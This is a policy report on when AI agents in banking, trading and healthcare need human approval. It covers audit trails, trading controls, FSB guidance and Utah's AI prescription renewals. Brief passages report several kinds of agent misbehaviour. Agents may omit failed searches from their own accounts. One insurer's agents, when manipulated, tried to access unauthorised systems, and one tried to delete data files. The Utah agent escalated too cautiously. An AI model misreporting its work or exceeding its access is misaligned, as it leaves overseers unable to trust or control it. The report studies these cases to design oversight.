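If several agents share the work, the trail must keep each agent's entries and show how they connect. A summary such as "the system sent the letter" would hide which agent made the decision and whose permission it used. The bank should record blocked actions as well as completed ones, since a sudden run of blocks may be the first sign of an attack or a faulty update.

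Software outside the agent should write the audit trail, because an agent can leave failed searches out of its own account. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the trail afterwards. Auto mode, for example, blocks changes to Claude Code's own session records by default.

With a complete trail, a program can compare every action with the bank's rules without access to the model. Besanson's program tests whether every relevant rule was checked, whether the check happened at an appropriate point, whether the system responded as the rule required, and whether someone with authority was behind the action. It found no discrepancies in the simulated SARC runs.

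A clean result means only that the system followed its written rules. If the bank's rule for identifying owners uses an outdated ownership threshold, the agent could miss owners in hundreds of files and every entry would still pass. Besanson therefore recommends that each rule have a named person responsible for it, a record of who approved it, a start date and a history of changes. When the law changes, the bank can find the rules that depend on it and the person who has to update them.

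## How have banks and financial markets divided the work?

Stock markets stopped relying on a person to approve each order well before language models existed. Once trading programs could send thousands of orders a second, nobody could review each one before it reached the exchange. People now decide which programs may trade and set their limits. Software checks every order against those limits, and someone can halt trading.

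### Limits that machines enforce

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no check on the way. The rule requires the broker to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. The controls must:

- reject an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
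- reject an order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it seems to duplicate another
- block orders that break trading rules or come from people without authority to trade

The limit on total exposure matters because a faulty program may send thousands of small orders that each look normal. Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately. The broker's chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply with the rule, but nobody signs off on individual orders.

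The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in the MiFID II directive and a detailed 2017 regulation, follow the same approach. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages a program sends. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on.

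The 2017 regulation keeps individual approval for exceptions. A firm can send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Such approvals should be rare enough for someone to think about each one.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers had to start complying with the Market Access Rule, it lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes what happened in detail.

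Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The technician who installed it missed one of the eight servers that routed orders, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the server ran the old code.

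The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades without retesting the old code, which now never stopped. While processing 212 customer orders, the server made over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Knight had controls that might have limited the damage, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop an order. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. Staff monitored the firm's positions on a system that didn't generate automatic alerts about financial exposure. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

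Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused orders to activate the old code on those servers too. A procedure for halting before diagnosing the problem would have been safer. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule and merged with another trading firm in 2013.

Approving each order would have been impractical at 1,500 trades a second, but another person could have checked the installation in a few minutes. Human approval would have been most useful when Knight changed the software, before trading began.

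### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

A bank can adapt trading controls for an agent that opens accounts or makes payments, but some of their value gets lost:

| Trading control | A similar control for an agent | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | A person approves payments above a set value | A small payment to a criminal |
| Limit on total exposure | A daily cap on total payments | A few wrong payments on a normal day |
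| Permitted price range | A fixed list of letters and recipients | The wrong letter from the list |
| Automatic halt until someone restarts the program | The agent stops after repeated blocks | Errors that no rule blocks |

These gaps exist mainly because an order is a short set of fields, such as a share's name, a price and a quantity. Software can easily tell that an order for 10 million shares is too large, but not that a company's third owner is missing from its file, because a front company's file may have the same length, format and risk score as an honest company's.

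Trading losses also appear quickly. Knight knew it had a serious problem the same morning, whereas a bank may take years to discover that it opened an account for a front company. Because a bank can't rely on losses to trigger a halt, it has to sample the agent's work for errors.

Agents are also harder to test, because an agent may handle the same file differently the next time. Knight's old code would have failed again under the same conditions, so a test of the eighth server could have exposed the fault. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some experts from finance, technology and universities questioned whether AI-driven markets pose new risks compared with algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI behaves less predictably than traditional deterministic systems and has different effects at scale.

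Members of the same group gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also impedes payments across the financial system. By contrast, when one firm stops trading, other firms can usually continue. A bank could reduce the risk to payments by handing the agent's work to people in stages instead of stopping everything, provided it still has enough people who can do it.

Knight's installation error is closer to what could go wrong with an agent. Consortium members noted that outside suppliers may change their AI products at short notice and that firms have limited control over these updates. A bank's agent could therefore start behaving differently without anyone at the bank installing anything.

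### What firms tell supervisors

Much of the pressure to move beyond human approval comes from the firms that would have to pay for that approval. At three Bank of England roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems.

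They made a similar argument about validation, the checks a bank carries out before it relies on a model. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Participants thought this was no longer workable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. That describes the technical problem reasonably well, but testing outcomes is also difficult when the bank can't observe them for years.

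The Bank published these views as a summary of what firms had said, not as its own policy. The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so readers can't compare a firm's opinion with how it uses agents. Most participants also saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium discussed what could take the place of approval. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month record the view that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. Members suggested wargaming, in which staff simulate failures and see how the system responds to unexpected data. They also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed software that carries out an action. In the example bank, the agent could recommend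 opening an account, but only the account system could open it.

Members also warned that testing each firm separately could miss a shared failure. If many banks' agents use the same model and make the same mistake about a type of company, each bank may see only a few odd files. Approval inside one bank wouldn't reveal the pattern either, and it might become visible only when someone compares banks.

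Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. These remarks don't remove any legal requirement for a person to decide.

### What the regulators' own documents state

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft guidance in June 2026 titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The guidance treats human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight. It suggests using this form where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. In other cases, people might respond to automated alerts, or set an agent's limits and manage its overall effects.

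For agents that handle money, the draft suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

A value threshold can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a payments agent makes 1,000 payments a day, of which 20 exceed £50,000 and account for 70% of the money. At six minutes each, people could review those 20 payments in two hours. But the agent could still send ten payments of £49,000 to the same account without approval. The bank would therefore also need a limit on the total, as brokers do under the Market Access Rule.

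Under the FSB draft, firms would also check whether the oversight works. They would reward the quality of oversight decisions and investigate reviewers who always accept an agent's recommendations. Staff who monitor a system after its release would come from outside the team that designed it. The draft accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but firms and individuals would remain accountable.

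The final version, published on 15 October after the consultation, calls for more human involvement, with clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems sensible, since a manager who thinks of an agent as a new colleague may assume it has common sense about things nobody wrote down.

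The final report also introduces "least agency", according to the Taiwanese news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026). A firm would give an agent only the authority and access it needs for its task. Each agent would also have its own identifier, so that investigators could distinguish its actions from an employee's. The practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

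In May, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, issued a toolkit for supervisors rather than firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and non-prescriptive, and as covering every type of AI, including agents, throughout a system's life. The toolkit therefore helps supervisors examine a firm's controls without specifying which actions need human approval.

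Singapore's IMDA gives the most direct advice on when to require human approval, recommending it for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its framework applies across industries. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, separately proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial firms, and these also cover agents.

### The gap in US guidance

US regulators have detailed guidance on the models banks use, but it doesn't cover agents. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which it shares with two other banking agencies, took effect in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. So it may not cover a bank's agent or the simple rule that stops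 the agent from opening an account.

US banks still face limits on how they use agents. Under one footnote, a bank's general risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Under another, supervisors may act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But US banks have no official description of adequate controls for an agent.

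The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A US version of the example bank could therefore apply SR 26-2 to a statistical model that scores customers' transactions, but not to the agent that identifies those customers' owners. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request would collect evidence and opinions without creating new duties.

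### Should banks keep approving individual actions?

Firms have a good argument that human approval doesn't scale, since it can create long queues without catching many errors. Trading also shows that a large industry can operate without a person approving each trade if it has strict limits and can halt trading quickly.

But trading limits work because people know which numbers to limit. Banks know much less about how agents fail. According to DIGIT, a case study in the FSB's final report describes a large life insurer that found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer could now write a rule against each of these actions, but it lacked the years of experience that a broker can use to set limits.

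Approval is also useful temporarily, while a bank learns where its agent goes wrong. Each rejection gives the bank an example it can turn into a test or a fixed rule. The FSB draft similarly recommends recording when people override an AI system and using the patterns to improve the system and its oversight. If the bank delegates too early, it may lose this evidence.

Whether approval is worth keeping in the long run depends on who can recognise a wrong action. Consider three bad payments:

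- The agent pays the same invoice twice. Software can compare invoice numbers, so it should block the second payment without asking anyone.
- An email that claims to come from a supplier gives new bank details. A person can telephone the supplier on a known number, so the bank should hold the payment until someone does.
- An employee has approved a false invoice, and all the paperwork agrees. A payments officer who sees only that paperwork will probably approve it too. The bank needs evidence from somewhere else, such as confirmation from the department that supposedly received the goods.

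Removing the payments officer would lose little protection in the first and last cases. In the middle case, it would also remove the telephone call, which is the only independent check. A bank that wants to replace human approval should therefore find out what its reviewers do before approving. Better software may replace reviewers who only read the agent's summary, but if they contact customers or consult other records, the replacement has to do that too.

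### What banks have delegated so far

Banks have published more about what their systems do than about how often those systems go wrong. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends scepticism about claims of AI adoption, since there is no clear definition of adoption or way to measure its returns.

One of the largest reported deployments fights card fraud. According to 葉's description of the FSB's final report, an unnamed multinational bank uses an agentic system to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day. Even at one signal per second, reviewing them all would take about 2,800 people working eight-hour shifts. The system is also responsible for 75% of the bank's rules for preventing card fraud. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

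This is an encouraging result, but the news report doesn't explain who approves a new rule before it takes effect. Approving rules would be far easier than approving transactions, since a person could test one rule on past data before it affected millions of payments. The fall in losses may also have other causes, such as criminals moving to other banks. And a bank can reduce fraud by blocking more payments, so the result is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, here the share of honest payments the system stopped.

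BNY, a large US bank, has used agents to check payment instructions and to fix security flaws in its software. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that these "digital employees" had their own logins and human managers. BNY assigned each one to a single team so none had wide access to the bank's information. An agent could find a flaw and write the fix, but then sent the code to a manager for approval. The newspaper gave no error rates for either job. BNY's separate logins match the FSB's later advice on identifying agents, although the FSB eventually dropped the comparison with employees.

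HSBC has published more about its compliance results, though its system is a machine-learning model, not a language-model agent. The model, developed with Google, looks for signs of money laundering and sends suspicious cases to human investigators. HSBC reports finding two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with 60% fewer false alarms. These are the bank's own figures, but they cover both detection and false alarms, which matters because a system could easily improve one by making the other worse.

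There is less public evidence on customer checks, the example bank's own field. Goldman Sachs has described which small decisions its onboarding agents make, and Citigroup has reported faster document reviews. The FSB draft mentions that firms have reported faster and more accurate identity checks, but its overview gives no figure. A bank planning to delegate step 2 would want to know how many owners an agent misses and how many of those omissions the officer at step 6 catches, but neither number can be found in Goldman's description or Citigroup's review times.

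### Who answers when nobody approved the action?

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named executives responsible for areas of a bank's business. The bank gives the regulator a written statement of each executive's responsibilities. If an AI agent sends a customer's passport details to a stranger, the regulator can therefore identify the executive in charge of that activity, even if nobody approved the message.

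The executive isn't automatically guilty. To hold them liable under the regime's "duty of responsibility", the regulator must show three things:

1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The executive was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The executive didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

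Much of the argument in an agent case would probably concern the third point. The regulator could ask why the bank delegated the task, what testing it did, who could stop the agent and how the executive responded to warnings. An executive who had approved none of the letters could still be liable for starting the agent without testing it properly, but might not be if they had tested it, sampled its work and stopped it promptly. Even then, the bank could face a penalty and have to compensate the customer.

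A case from before language-model agents shows how this can work. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then had trouble using their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It used a related conduct rule that also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps. Abarca hadn't approved the individual transactions that failed, but the regulator found that he hadn't done enough to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the supplier running the platform, or to get assurance that the supplier was ready.

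The decision is a warning to executives who rely on an AI supplier's promises. Suppose the supplier of the example bank's agent updates the model overnight, and the new version starts mentioning suspicions of money laundering in letters. The executive can't inspect the model's inner workings, but could have taken two steps that a regulator can check: requiring notice of updates in the contract, and having staff run the stored test cases before the new version sent any letters.

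British rules also make individuals responsible for automated systems that take many actions nobody sees. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to certify each year that anyone who approves the deployment of trading algorithms is fit for the job. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, SS1/23, banks should give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing that risk.

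This kind of accountability can't fully replace an approval gate. It gives an executive a reason to build good controls, but it takes effect only after an error has happened, and a fine can't undo the leak of a customer's passport details. It also works badly if the executive can't delay a launch or hire more reviewers. At the example bank, the person accountable for the 360 routine letters a day should therefore be able to stop them without asking the sales team.

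## How have medicine and health insurance divided the work?

There is more published evidence on how well AI systems perform in health care than in banking, and the human reviewer's role varies more. Utah lets an agent process prescription renewals and plans to reduce physicians' review in stages. In a Swedish trial, a radiologist read every breast scan, and AI was used to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Some US rules require a clinician to make the decision when payment for treatment is refused, but not when it is approved. Draft EU rules on making medicines would exclude language models from critical uses.

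### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, launched its prescription renewal service in Utah in January 2026. State officials called it the first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in such medical decisions, according to Medical Economics (2026). A patient with a chronic condition can ask for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

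The process appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the agent reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The agent checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
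4. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or escalates.

The agent must also escalate if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician themselves.

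The 192 drugs on the original list vary widely in risk. Wrongly renewing vitamin D does little harm. Apixaban, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding. But a patient who runs out of it may have a stroke, so refusing to renew it isn't necessarily safer. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The agreement moves the physician back in three phases:

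| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

A total of 250 patients across 192 drugs averages barely more than one patient per drug. The state later tightened the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals before it can leave phase 1, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, physicians will have to review 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. Even if they found no errors in a group's 250 renewals, the group's true error rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three.

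If physicians review a sample only once a month in phase 3, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken most of the pills before anyone reads the file. For phase 2, the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%.

### How often physicians agreed with the agent

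Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the physicians' verdicts on each group, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
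| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought the agent was too cautious | 9 |

If the physicians were right, about 26 of the 100 requests needed a person. The agent escalated 19 of those, a hit rate of about 75%, and its false-alarm rate was about 12%.

When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals, and counting either physician's approval raises the agent's hit rate to about 90%. But the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, and nobody published a second opinion on the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agent's score.

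The more serious limitation is that physicians judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the agent didn't ask, the renewal may have looked reasonable to the physician. The bank officer who reads only the agent's list of owners has the same problem. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal such omissions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better use of those records among the programme's improvements.

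According to the slides, clinicians also agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but clinicians working from the same incomplete notes may agree and still be wrong. The reviewers in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an outside evaluation.

Utah set a clearer standard for its second renewal programme, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have fallen short, although the two programmes cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

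A numerical threshold makes it harder for anyone to explain away poor results. It also gives a company's physicians a reason to agree with the agent, because each disagreement delays the next phase. The state could reduce this problem by adding fictional patients with hidden drug interactions and measuring how many of these the agent and the physicians each catch.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had given the office its own analyses of cases where the agent and the physicians disagreed, and none of the reported cases rated worse than "minor-to-moderate" on a published framework for medical risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.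 The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### Why medical bodies objected

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for each refill, since doses, side effects and other medicines change. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the concern about phase 1 but not the concern about what happens after phase 1.

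In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose independent renewals until outside researchers had shown they were safe. The College argued in its letter that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and that an evaluation should look for clinically significant problems the agent misses. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected more broadly, telling Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

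Much of this dispute depends on how physicians renew prescriptions now. Doctronic's proposal states that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient. If so, an agent that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than the practice it replaces. If most clinicians reassess the patient, as the board thinks they should, the agent has to match a much higher standard. Researchers could compare the agent with current practice by sending the same test patients to the agent and to ordinary clinics. The published results compare the agent only with physicians who read its notes.

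*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, argues that easy renewals may mean missed chances to find other health problems, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. No agreement rate would measure this risk. Utah's agreement partly addresses it by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

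### Who is liable, and how far the programme has spread

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals, or discipline the physician named on a prescription merely for relying on the software. Patients can still sue. The commentary had criticised Doctronic's terms of service for disclaiming liability, and the state now forbids companies in the programme from disclaiming it broadly. The companies must also insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI, and issue every prescription under a licensed physician's name.

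From phase 2, the physician's name will be on renewals that the physician hasn't yet read. The arrangement resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, except that the state has promised not to discipline the physician for it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who has criticised the programme, explained in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled how to divide the blame because few such claims have reached them. She considers most of the drugs low-risk but worries about "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use soon leads to much larger ones.

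Utah has quickly expanded AI prescribing. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a programme there in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, not just renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

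Nolla's system writes first prescriptions, which sound riskier than renewals, but it can choose only from pre-approved creams and other skin treatments, and it can't treat severe acne. A wrong prescription from that list is probably easier to correct than a wrong renewal of a blood thinner. Nolla's reviews are also more frequent than Doctronic's will be in phase 3. It would make sense to base the frequency of review on how quickly each drug can do harm, whichever company prescribes it.

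Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### A second reader for the riskiest breast scans

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

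If a tenth of scans score 10, each scan needs 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues in 2023 found 44% fewer readings.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
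| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group. Its rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's main purpose was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, which it did.

The increase in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% should be interpreted cautiously, because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

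A radiologist still read every scan in the trial, and AI saved hours by reducing second readings of scans that probably showed nothing. The radiologists looked at the scans themselves rather than a summary, so they could find a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the readings differently and how much came from the marks on the scans. It also provides no evidence about letting AI read the low-risk scans alone.

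### Insurers' denials in 1.2 seconds

US health insurers decide whether to pay for treatment, either before or after the patient receives it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Software called PxDx picked out claims in which the test or procedure didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

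At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors could sign that many denials only because they weren't reviewing the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and didn't deny anyone care because it checked common, low-cost procedures after patients had received them. The distinction between denying payment and denying care is fair, although a patient could still end up with the bill. It's also unclear what the doctor's signature was for if the software only matched codes.

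Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one case proceed. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that relying on PxDx broke that promise. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's documents had also promised that clinical staff would make decisions. Neither judge decided whether the insurer was at fault, but both rulings suggest that a company can create a duty of human review by promising it to customers.

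### Should a person have to refuse but not approve?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make those decisions after considering the patient's own circumstances, but software can still approve requests.

Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, applies a similar rule in its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company refuses it.

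It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently. Wrongly approving a treatment costs the insurer money, so it already has a reason to prevent that mistake, whereas wrongly refusing one saves it money and leaves the patient without care. An approval also usually confirms what the patient's doctor ordered, so a clinician has already considered the case. Finally, letting software approve requests without review saves clinicians time. If software approves 90% of 10,000 requests and a clinician spends ten minutes on each of the rest, the reviews take 167 hours instead of 1,667.

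The argument is weaker when a wrong approval hurts someone other than the insurer. An unnecessary knee operation exposes the patient to surgical risks, and fraudulent claims raise everyone's premiums. The argument doesn't apply to the example bank, where a wrong approval can harm victims of financial crime, and the coming EU rules rightly require a person for both approvals and refusals. It also doesn't apply in Utah, where the agent's "yes" is the prescription. From phase 2, no clinician will have considered whether the patient still needs the drug before the pharmacy receives the prescription.

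Requiring that a clinician make any denial also does little if the clinician can do so in 1.2 seconds. Doctors were already signing Cigna's denials. California's requirement to consider the individual patient should help, but a regulator would have to check how long reviews take and how many denials patients overturn on appeal. Another problem with WISeR is that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. Medicare adjusts the payment for quality, but the reviewing clinicians still work for a company that earns more when they refuse.

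### Agents that draft orders for a signature

In hospitals and clinics, an agent can search a patient's record, draft a reply to a message or queue an order for a test. Nothing takes effect until a clinician signs, so the signature is an ordinary approval gate.

Researchers at Stanford tested AI agents in *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by clinicians. The best model completed about 70% of the tasks, including 85% of those that involved looking something up but only 54% of those that changed the record, such as placing an order. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the overall figures are out of date, but the gap between looking things up and changing the record is a good reason to test the two separately.

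In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to simulated patients' messages could cause severe harm if sent unedited. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would catch such errors before sending a reply. They gave 20 primary care physicians a set of drafts, four of which contained mistakes. Most of the physicians missed each mistake, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

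Orders may be harder to check than messages. Suppose an agent queues a potassium order for a patient because it read last month's blood test instead of today's. The drug, dose and patient's name all look right, and only the date of the test would reveal the mistake. The screen should show the test result and its date beside the order, and the software could block the order if a newer result exists.

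### Keeping language models out of critical manufacturing steps

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an annex on AI, Annex 22, to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules for drug manufacturers. It consulted on the draft until October, and the final text may differ.

The draft counts a use as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For critical uses, it allows only models that stop learning once they are in service and always give the same output for the same input. A fixed model that spots cracked vials on a production line could qualify. The draft says generative AI and language models shouldn't be used for critical work, even with a person checking them. They can help with less critical work, such as drafting training material, if a qualified person takes responsibility for the result.

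This is stricter than anything in the other cases, and it avoids relying on a reviewer to catch an unpredictable system's errors. But it means a manufacturer can't use a language model in a critical step, even with strong evidence that the model outperforms its staff.

If a firm tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft also sensibly requires the firm to train that person and monitor how consistently they perform, as with any other manual process. Few approval gates in banking or medicine come with such a requirement.

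### How the cases compare

| Case | Volume | Can someone undo an error? | Can the reviewer check the result? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | Small so far, but could be very large | The patient can stop the drug, but may already have suffered harm | Only partly, if the agent gathered all the information | Small sample, judged mostly by the company's physicians |
| Swedish screening | Large | A follow-up test can clear a false alarm; a missed cancer may grow | Yes, from the original scan | Large randomised trial |
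| Insurance denials | Very large | Often, on appeal, though a delay in care can do harm | Yes, if the reviewer opens the medical record | Press reports and court cases |
| Drafted orders and messages | Large | Yes before the signature, only partly afterwards | Yes, if the clinician opens the record | Simulations, mostly with older models |
| Critical steps in making drugs | Large | A recall comes too late for patients who have taken the drug | Easily for a cracked vial, less so for a hidden impurity | A precaution, not a trial result |

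The strongest evidence comes from Sweden, where AI changed how much review each case received but a person still saw every case. Utah plans to delegate much more on far weaker evidence. That may turn out well for the safer drugs on its list, but the physicians' agreement so far doesn't justify it for the riskier ones. Volume alone is a poor reason to delegate, since Cigna had a huge number of claims and its doctors' signatures added almost nothing.

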